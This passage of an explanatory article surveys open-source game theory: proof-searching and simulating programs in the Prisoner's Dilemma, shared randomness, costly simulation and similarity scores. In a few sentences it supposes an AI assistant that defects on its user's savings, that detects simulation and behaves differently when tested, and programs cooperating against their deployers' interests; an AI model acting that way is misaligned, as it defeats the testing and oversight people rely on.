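
Both programs were looking for proofs of true statements, but neither statement has a proof short enough.

The symmetry comes from the proof system, so the result holds for that system and might not hold for every k in one that treats C and D differently. The programs also need the same limit. If one program's limit is ten characters, its search is bound to fail, and an opponent with a large enough limit can prove this:

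| DUPOC's limit | CUPOD's limit | DUPOC's action | CUPOD's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | k | D | C |
| Very large | 10 characters | C | C |
| 10 characters | Very large | D | D |

### A program that defects against everyone

DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", is meant to avoid being exploited. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell posed its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k.

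For any opponent X, let p be the statement "DIMCID(k) defects against X" and q the statement "X defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID(k) searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is logically equivalent to "p or q".

1. Suppose p has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. A few more characters turn it into a proof of "p or q", which fits within k.
3. DIMCID(k) finds that proof and defects, so p is true.
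4. The system can prove steps 1 to 3 for every large k, so by the bounded theorem p holds above some threshold.

The argument never uses q, so it applies to every opponent, though the threshold may depend on the opponent. Even against CooperateBot, which never defects, the implication is true because DIMCID's own defection makes the "if" part false. The original answer looks right because CooperateBot's cooperation seems to make the implication false.

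CIMCIC cooperates only if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so it does not cooperate with everyone. A proof that CIMCIC cooperates is not enough, because it leaves open whether the opponent does.

### Proving that a search fails

The outcome of some matches depends on a statement that is true only because another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a failure can be surprisingly hard to prove. Their AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, and the proved statement would then be false, so a sound system has no such proof. AntiBot therefore defects, but any proof that it does so must be longer than k characters.

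Nobody knows how much longer these proofs must be in general. The answer is related to how many characters the system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. It can always prove this, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. The proof must be at least as long as some small power of n, but it is not known whether roughly n characters can be enough. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem settled the version of this question without a length limit, which is whether such a system can prove its own consistency.

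Before a PrudentBot with limited proofs cooperates with DUPOC, it must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DUPOC's search fails. The original PrudentBot used the stronger system PA+1 for this step, but Duclaux and colleagues' programs all use the same proof system. Their PrudentBot(k) defects against CooperateBot, as intended. If the proof that DUPOC's search fails fits within the limit k, PrudentBot(k) cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy. If it doesn't fit, both programs defect in each of these pairings. Duclaux and colleagues don't know whether it fits, so they can't say whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with itself.

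### The ten open problems of 2022

Critch, Dennis and Russell listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues settle numbers 3, 6 and 9 for their proof system and make progress on number 5.

| | Problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers directly to itself | Open |
| 2 | Find when a population containing DUPOCs evolves to reward easily verified cooperation | Open |
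| 3 | DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled: D, C |
| 4 | Get two DUPOCs to cooperate on an ordinary computer | Open |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to questions about proof length; C, C and C, D and D, D all remain possible |
| 6 | DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: D, D for large k |
| 7 | Extend the bounded theorem to a full provability logic that tracks proof lengths | Open |
| 8 | Make the program that computes modal agents' actions report the proof lengths they need | Open |
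| 9 | Build PrudentBot with limited proofs | Settled: it exists, though some of its matches are undecided |
| 10 | Build an agent for a game with a third, more harmful action, which aims for mutual cooperation and, failing that, mutual defection | Open |

The answer to problem 6 follows from the result about DIMCID. DIMCID defects against everyone, so DUPOC cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, and DUPOC defects too. The forum post *Open technical problem* discusses problem 1, where the goal is to make Löb's theorem more intuitive. The desired proof would begin by stating what it proves, infer that the statement has a proof, and then use the theorem's assumption to conclude that the statement is true.

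### What the Lean proofs cover

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean. The earlier Lean library for modal agents had no limits on proof length. The new one includes the proof system, the bounded theorem, the exchange of C and D, the correction about DIMCID, and every pairing among twelve programs, including each program with its copy. They prove the outcome for 69 of these 78 pairings, and for the other nine they prove how it depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit. The library also covers programs that have only partial information about each other.

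The library has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 prove the bound on the computation needed to check a proof. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs, which means checking ten definitions and an existing library of mathematical logic.

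The Lean proofs establish what the programs would do without anyone having to run their searches, which Duclaux and colleagues call computationally impractical. Many of the outcomes hold only for "sufficiently large" k, and no minimum value is given.

### Search time and readable code

The time needed to find a proof by blind search grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch, Dennis and Russell's sample code tries strings made from 100 printable characters. Even at ten characters, which is too short for any useful proof, there are 10²⁰ possible strings, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

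The order of the search doesn't affect the outcome, so a program can try promising proofs first. If two DUPOCs both begin with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. DUPOC could also safely accept a proof from its opponent if it checks the proof, because all it needs is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates. But the proof depends on how both programs are written, so the more freedom designers have, the less likely a ready-made proof is to fit.

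Programs designed differently can also make do with shorter proofs. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to prove cooperation in a group, with proofs about a third as long or complex as those that go through Löb's theorem. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove "□E → E":

1. E trivially implies "□E → E", so a proof of E gives a proof of "□E → E".
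2. A proof of "□E → E" makes every agent cooperate, so E is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that □E → E.
4. The agents can find this proof, so they all cooperate.

Even a guided search may fail if the opponent's code is too tangled to analyse. DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of programs that Critch calls G-fair, which are roughly those that always cooperate with an opponent whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. But if DUPOC can't find a proof of at most k characters that a program will cooperate, it defects, just as Drescher's Predictor leaves the box empty for a one-boxer whose code it can't follow. An unreadable program that cooperates anyway gets 0 while DUPOC gets 3, so its designer has an incentive to write clearer code.

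## Can programs cooperate by running each other?

A program that runs its opponent needs only the resulting action, so unlike DUPOC it doesn't have to analyse the opponent's code. The simplest such program, which I'll call CopyBot, runs the opponent on CopyBot's own code and returns the same action.

CopyBot works well if only one player uses it. An opponent gets 2 by cooperating with CopyBot and 1 by defecting, so a player who knows she faces CopyBot should submit a program that cooperates. But two CopyBots never return an action, because each runs the other in an infinite regress. This regress led Barasz and colleagues to use proofs instead.

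A time limit stops the runs but doesn't make cooperation safe. Suppose each program gives its simulation one second and defects if no answer arrives. Each program's clock starts before its simulated opponent's, so its time runs out first, and both programs defect. If they instead cooperate when time runs out, they cooperate with each other, but an opponent can waste two seconds, defect and get 3.

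### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress with a random draw. His program is now usually called ε-grounded FairBot:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return X(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

If both players submit it with ε = 0.05, player 1's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs player 1's program again, and so on. This chain lasts more than n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε = 20 runs, counting the first, unsimulated run, and it exceeds 100 runs only about 0.6% of the time.

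The last run in the chain returns C. Each earlier run copies the action of the run after it, so player 1's program cooperates. Player 2's program goes through a separate chain and cooperates too.

The small probability also determines which action the programs take, because the chain can end only in cooperation. A program that defected with probability ε and otherwise copied its opponent would always defect against itself. Proof-based programs show the reverse pattern, since two DUPOCs take the action that requires finding a proof rather than their default. Oesterheld notes that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so CopyBot and ε-grounded FairBot also cooperate.

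The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the players meet only once, and the earlier rounds take place in simulation.

### What a defector earns

Let q be the probability that an opponent cooperates when it reads ε-grounded FairBot's code. In the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, a player's payoff is 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. Since ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, the opponent expects

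1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

DefectBot has a q of 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 when ε = 0.05. A cooperator earns 2. The payoff rises with q as long as ε is below ½, so no program can earn more than 2, and two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. At ½ every opponent earns 2, and above ½ DefectBot does best. This limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It rises to ⅔ in Oesterheld's 2022 note, where mutual cooperation gives 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 4.

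The calculation uses the same q for the simulated run and the real one because the opponent reads the same code in both and can't tell them apart. It therefore can't be programmed to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

| ε | Average runs against its copy | DefectBot's payoff against it | Its payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
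| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

Strictly speaking, ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the simulations, since every chain between two such programs ends in cooperation.

### Other games for two players

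The same method can turn some strategies for a repeated game into programs for a single game. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, treats the result as the opponent's last move, and responds as the strategy would. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

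This excludes strategies that need more memory. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, needs the whole history. Another strategy repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it needs a record of its own last move.

The method also fails to sustain some outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Cooper and colleagues, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give an example in which player 1 has $3 to keep or send. If she sends it, the money doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4:

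| | Greedy | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Send | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the result is Fair. Player 2 can submit a program that is greedy with probability q. The simulated run and the real one make separate random draws, so player 2 expects

(1 − q)(6q + 2(1 − q)) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

This is 2.25 when q is ¼, which beats the 2 she gets by always being fair. Player 1 leaves much of player 2's greed unpunished and sometimes withholds the money when she would have been fair. For an agreed pair of actions, such a program can deter rare deviations only if the deviator loses at least as much from the punishment as she gains by deviating. The loss is 2 in both games, but the gain is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 4 here.

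Player 1 can fix this by running the other program twice and sending the money only if both results are Fair. Player 2 then expects 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is never more than 2. This works because player 2's program can return Fair without running anything. If both programs ran each other twice, the simulations would multiply.

### Why a third player makes the runs multiply

In a three-player game, the obvious extension is for each program to run both opponents unless it stops at random. If the probability of stopping is ε = 0.05, each program starts an average of 1.9 others, so the tenth level has about 600 programs on average.

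Let h be the probability that a program eventually stops. It stops if it cooperates at once, or if both of the runs it starts stop, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The equation for the probability that the program ever returns an action has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below ½, the probability cannot exceed the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the program has only about a 5% chance of ever returning an action.

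If each program runs only one randomly chosen opponent, the simulations form a single chain instead of branching. This is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2 for herself. Here, each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the opponent it runs. With ε = 0.05, a player who always defects expects about 2.19, compared with 3 for cooperating. Using these programs is an equilibrium for any positive ε up to ⅓.

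The approach fails when a punishment has to target one player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may have been responding to a simulated defection by player 3. A single run doesn't show which, and punishing the wrong player rewards the one who defected first.

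### Making every simulation stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Suppose all the players' programs have access to the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts the entries before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds it will simulate.
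2. If T is 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it works out what happened in each earlier round by running every program, including itself, on a shortened sequence. It removes the first T entries for round 1, the first T − 1 for round 2, and so on, down to one entry for round T.
4. It responds to the whole history as its strategy for the repeated game prescribes.

If ε = 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, then T is 2, because two entries come before the first one below 0.05. For round 1, the program runs every player's program on the sequence starting at 0.03, and they all play their opening moves. For round 2, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.31, and they respond to round 1. The real programs then respond to both rounds. Every simulation stops by the time it reaches 0.03, however many players there are. A simulated program never receives the entries before its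 starting point, so it can't determine whether another round follows.

Many of these runs repeat each other. Without a way to reuse results, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs stop with probability 1. A three-player game has only three distinct runs per round, so if programs store each result, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

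With a small enough ε, these programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than her minmax payoff. That includes outcomes the players can reach only with a shared coin, such as a payoff of 5 each in the game where exactly one player should fight. It also includes full cooperation in the game with targeted punishments, because player 1's program now has the whole history and can identify the first defector.

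This approach requires more coordination because the programs need the same source of random numbers. If they use different values of ε, they still stop, but their play no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game. The players could create the random sequence themselves if each included a random seed in her program and the programs combined the seeds. However, a finite seed implies a last possible round, and a program that detected it was in that round could defect safely.

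The programs must also punish any opponent that reads a private random number to choose its action, because by Rice's theorem they can't always determine whether the number affects that action. Oesterheld gives the example of choosing a password. A player who had to use the shared random numbers would choose one that everyone could work out, and only the threat of punishment would stop the others from using it.

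### What private randomness cannot achieve

Without a shared sequence, each program can still follow the four steps using its own random numbers. The programs stop, but each one simulates a different history. If two players need to punish a third together, one may find a defection in its simulation while the other finds that everyone cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

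Pirate 1 can profit by defecting with probability ¾. Her program bases this decision on a random number that stays the same in every round of a given simulation, so each of the other pirates finds her defecting either in every round or in none. Each finds a defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what she does in the real game. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and she expects

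9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75

If they respond by defecting, she still expects about 10.66. Either is better than the 10 she gets by cooperating.

Looking further back or choosing different stopping probabilities doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying only on simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared randomness, as long as the programs don't punish others by running forever. Programs that compare text can sustain it. The definition of "relying only on simulation" restricts which programs a program may run its opponent against, because it could otherwise get information about the opponent's wording by running it against a text-comparing program.

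Private randomness is enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. It then doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game with targeted punishments both have this form. In the second game, a defector gains 5 but loses 3 when player 1 punishes her and another 3 when the remaining player defects in response. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below ⅙. It is still not known exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games.

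### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, get the same result as shared randomness by having the agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game together before they choose. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

A single simulation does not help agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, an agent that has watched a simulation knows it is real and has nothing to lose by defecting. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on, but each time there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device will not run a simulation. An agent that has watched several simulations may still be inside another one.

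The result is equivalent to a repeated game in reverse, because the deepest simulation finishes first and serves as round one. If the device runs each requested simulation with probability p, then exactly k simulations come before the real choice with probability pᵏ(1 − p). In a repeated game where players value each round at p times the one before, the round after the first k has the same share of the total weight. Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies here too.

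Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then defect forever. An agent that has seen no defection is in the real game with probability 0.01. If it defects, it gets 3 if the game is real. In the other 99% of cases, the agents outside its simulation see the defection and defect, so it gets 1. Its expected payoff from defecting is therefore 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. With ε = 0.01, this matches the expected payoff of 1 + 2ε for defecting against ε-grounded FairBot.

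A CDT agent can accept this reasoning, just as it can take one box if it might be the Predictor's simulation. Here too, the agent must care about the real payoff even if the agent itself is simulated. It must also be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, which may be hard to arrange for a capable agent that can run its own tests.

The device also permits unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of earlier simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect forever otherwise. With a 1% chance of refusal, the exploited agent's expected payoff would be about 1.8 and the other's about 2.1. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if they all agree to, which would at least rule out results worse than ordinary play.

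Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as roughly a version of this device that needs no central operator.

### When one program simulates and the other searches for proofs

Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld's note proves this for ε-grounded FairBot and DUPOC, setting aside DUPOC's length limit for simplicity:

1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates.
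2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies DUPOC.
3. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

DUPOC finds the proof, and both programs cooperate. CIMCIC needs a shorter proof, because line 2, with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC, is already the implication it looks for.

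PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against ε-grounded FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if this threshold is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate at a threshold of 95%, but PrudentBot would defect at 99%.

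| | ε-grounded FairBot | DUPOC(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed against its copy | About 1/ε runs | A proof search, which is very slow unless guided |
| Opponent with unreadable code | Runs it and copies the result | Defects |
| DefectBot | Cooperates with probability ε | Defects |
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates, if k is large enough |

Filan finds the repeated simulation wasteful, since proving that two proof-based programs cooperate takes a fixed amount of computation, while the number of runs grows as ε shrinks. But ε doesn't have to be tiny, and 20 runs of a short program take almost no time. Proofs are better when each run takes a lot of computation and a ready-made proof fits the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues favour simulation for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. When ε-grounded FairBot plays against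 DUPOC, it usually has to run DUPOC, including its proof search.

### Should a simulating program exploit CooperateBot?

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Adding PrudentBot's test once makes the program much less likely to cooperate with its own copy. With the test, unless the program cooperates at once, it first runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates. Its copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the program sometimes treats the copy as a CooperateBot and defects. Each run in the chain of simulations is then about as likely to end the chain with defection as with cooperation, and the probability that the program cooperates with its copy falls to 1/(2 − ε), or 51% when ε is 0.05. Testing twice, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates both times, raises this to about 95%.

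There may also be a reason not to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld describes a player who picks a program at random from a list. Level 0 is CooperateBot, level 1 cooperates with anyone who cooperates with level 0, level 2 cooperates with anyone who cooperates with level 1, and so on. Suppose the player picks level k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, with ε = 0.05. Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 with probability 0.05, but it also makes level 1 defect, which loses 2 with probability 0.0475. On average, defecting against CooperateBot therefore gains 0.05 and loses 0.095.

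Whether this matters depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld would suspect such a scheme if an expert on program games submitted a CooperateBot. If most other people submitted one, he would guess that they had made a mistake and that he could safely defect.

### Testing for good intentions instead

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 forum post, tries to avoid both nested simulations and difficult proofs. It proposes checking whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent won't exploit a program it believes will cooperate.

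The first test runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This takes only two nested runs against ε-grounded FairBot. But an opponent can recognise CooperateBot as a program that ignores its input, cooperate with it, and defect against the program running the test. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this exploit because it runs the opponent on the same code the opponent reads in the real game.

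The second test edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the tester with "C". The tester cooperates if the edited program can no longer defect. ε-grounded FairBot passes because, after the edit, it cooperates whether or not it stops at once. The tester fails its own test, however. It inspects opponents without running them, so its code contains no simulation to replace. The analysis therefore reaches no conclusion, and two copies of the tester defect against each other.

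Even a correct verdict may not lead to mutual cooperation. Consider a program that simulates its opponent and copies its move, but defects if the simulation takes more than one second. It passes the test because the edit removes the slow simulation. In the real game, simulating the tester may take too long, so the program defects while the tester cooperates and gets 0. One commenter suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it runs. That would guarantee that the simulations end, but a program that used up its allowance would still need a default action.

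## What changes when inspection is one-sided, costly or partial?

Programs that run each other, or search for proofs about each other, need free and full access to each other's code. Someone who deals with a company's software usually has less access. She may have to pay for an analysis of the program, the program may have no information about her, and the analysis may reveal only part of what the program will do.

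### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and may let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the savings and the profit. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

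| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble gains by having it defect, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose Bobble shares the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and find out what the assistant will do. She then trusts the assistant only if it is going to cooperate. This works only if the assistant can't detect the simulation and behave differently in it.

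This doesn't make Bobble fully reliable. If Bobble were sure to cooperate, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. In the equilibrium where they do business, both sides randomise, and each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options:

- If Bobble defects with probability d, blind trust is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d is 7%.
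- If Alice trusts blindly with probability t and otherwise simulates, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150t by defecting. These are equal when t is 1/6.

Alice expects $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000. The old result remains an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, even simulating isn't worth its price, so Alice walks out.

If Bobble defects with probability d, simulating Bobble is worth 100d thousand dollars more to Alice than blind trust, before the cost of simulating, because it saves her from losing $100,000 whenever Bobble defects. Alice will sometimes simulate and sometimes trust only if this benefit exactly equals the cost. She would learn nothing from simulating a player who always does the same thing, so as long as simulating costs money, she will pay for it only if Bobble sometimes defects.

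| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest, but it doesn't make Alice check more often. How often she checks depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which the cost of simulation doesn't affect. If simulation costs more than $20,000, walking out is the only equilibrium outcome.

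### When simulation helps and when it harms

Low-cost simulation helps both players if only a lack of trust keeps them from a better outcome. Kovařík and colleagues consider what would happen if the player who might be simulated could publicly commit to one action and the other player then chose her best response. If the best such commitment always leaves both players better off than every Nash equilibrium of the original game, then, apart from certain ties, simulation at a low enough cost adds an equilibrium that both prefer to all the original ones. Alice's game meets this condition, since Bobble would commit to cooperating and each would get 25 instead of nothing.

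Simulation can also prevent cooperation that would happen without it. In another of their games, player 1 invites player 2 to join a start-up that will earn each of them 100. Player 2 puts her share in an account with a random four-letter password. Player 1 may try to guess it, which earns him 200 if he is right and −999 if he is wrong. With 456,976 possible passwords, he doesn't try, so the project goes ahead. But if he can simulate her choice of password at low cost, he will steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and turns down the project, which leaves both worse off than if simulation had been too expensive to use.

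Even a free simulation that nobody has to use can hurt the player who gets it. Suppose the row player can simulate the column player in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player picks Left, which earns her 1 more than Right in either row. The row player answers with Down and gets 2. If the column player expects him to simulate her, she can pick Right, knowing that he will see this and answer with Up. This raises her payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers his from 2 to 1. It is an equilibrium when simulation is free. The row player would like to promise not to simulate her, but she can't check whether he has.

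### Programs whose random choices nobody can predict

In these games, a simulation reveals the action itself, even if the program picks it at random. This is a strong assumption, since a program can take its random numbers from a physical device. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the simulator learns only the program's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, simulating a program that picks each move a third of the time then gives the simulator no useful information.

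Their version of the trust game has slightly different payoffs. Bob submits a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate it. She may also have the option of trusting it only partly, for instance by keeping her money where it earns less but is harder to steal. In thousands of dollars:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it fully | 20 each | Alice loses 100, Bob gains 100 |
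| Alice trusts it partly | 10 each | Alice loses 25, Bob gains 25 |
| Alice walks out | Nothing for either | Nothing for either |

In the game without partial trust, if Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates, he can do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the figure to 100/120, or about 83%, where trusting the robot is worth nothing to her. Alice needs 85% to recover the cost of the simulation, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can go below 85%. Since she can foresee that simulating will only lose her $2,000, she doesn't do it, and walking out is again the only equilibrium result.

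Partial trust stops the slide earlier. Below 75/85, or about 88%, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, and her switching would leave Bob worse off. At 88%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. Her expected payoff is about $3,400, and Bob's is about $17,200.

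This works only if the robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own, letting the simulator learn the simulated player's probabilities never adds an equilibrium that both prefer. They also find games where this weaker kind of simulation helps more than the stronger kind. If players have to protect their profits with passwords, a simulation that reveals only probabilities can establish trust without exposing the passwords.

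### Leaks

A player may also find out about another's plans by accident. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies players who believe that if they changed their strategy, others might change theirs in response. In its example, each of two firms can sue the other for a small reward r, and being sued costs a firm p. Each believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will then sue as well. Not suing is better if εp is greater than r. In the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's defection lowers it by 2, so ε must be above ½. Players need only beliefs about how others would respond, not the shared code or stated response rules of program games. If any belief is allowed, one can rule out an action only when its best possible result is worse than the worst result of some other action.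 Cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so the theory permits cooperation without predicting it. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in such dilemmas.

### A single number for similarity

Programs can also cooperate if all they learn about each other is how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) give each program a single number that measures, with some noise, how much the two programs differ. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate might supply this number.

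In a simple case, each player submits a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than her threshold. That number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the distance is ¼. The first program cooperates if its random amount is at most ¼, and the second if its random amount is at most ½, so they cooperate with probabilities ¼ and ½.

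If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers hers by some x up to ½:

1. The distance between the thresholds is now x, so player 2's program defects with probability x.
2. Player 1's program defects with probability 2x, because its threshold has fallen by x and the distance has risen by x.
3. In the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, her own defections gain her 2x, and the other program's defections cost her 2 × x. She breaks even.

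If the other player's cooperation were worth 3 to her instead of 2, she would lose x. Therefore, both programs cooperating is an equilibrium in either game. Any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which the programs cooperate only some of the time. A pair of thresholds so low that both programs always defect is an equilibrium too.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable score, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least her minmax payoff. The score can be as simple as 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, with each program punishing the other if it receives a 1. The result is a little less impressive because whoever computes this score is doing CliqueBot's comparison for the programs.

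A specially designed score like this can also support equilibria with unequal payoffs. More natural scores treat both players alike, never rate a program as closer to a different program than to its own copy, and give little information when the programs are very different. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibria under such scores give both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

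A similarity score is also easier for a neural network to use than another network's full code, because reading the code would require an input at least as large as the network itself. In experiments from 2022, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each network scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended near mutual defection. Cooperating with similar programs benefits a network only if the other network already does the same, and a network with random settings doesn't.

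For another 28 pairs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began to train against each other. Of these pairs, 26 went on to cooperate partly, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. Learning to tell a copy from a random network in the first stage doesn't teach a network to recognise a skilled opponent that will defect.

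### Deviations that the other program cannot see

Instead of a score, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, which lists the programs the opponent might be and the probability of each. The opponent's real program determines the list, but the list need not identify that program. The researchers treat the amount of information as a design choice, partly because cooperation between programs may go against the interests of the people who deploy them.

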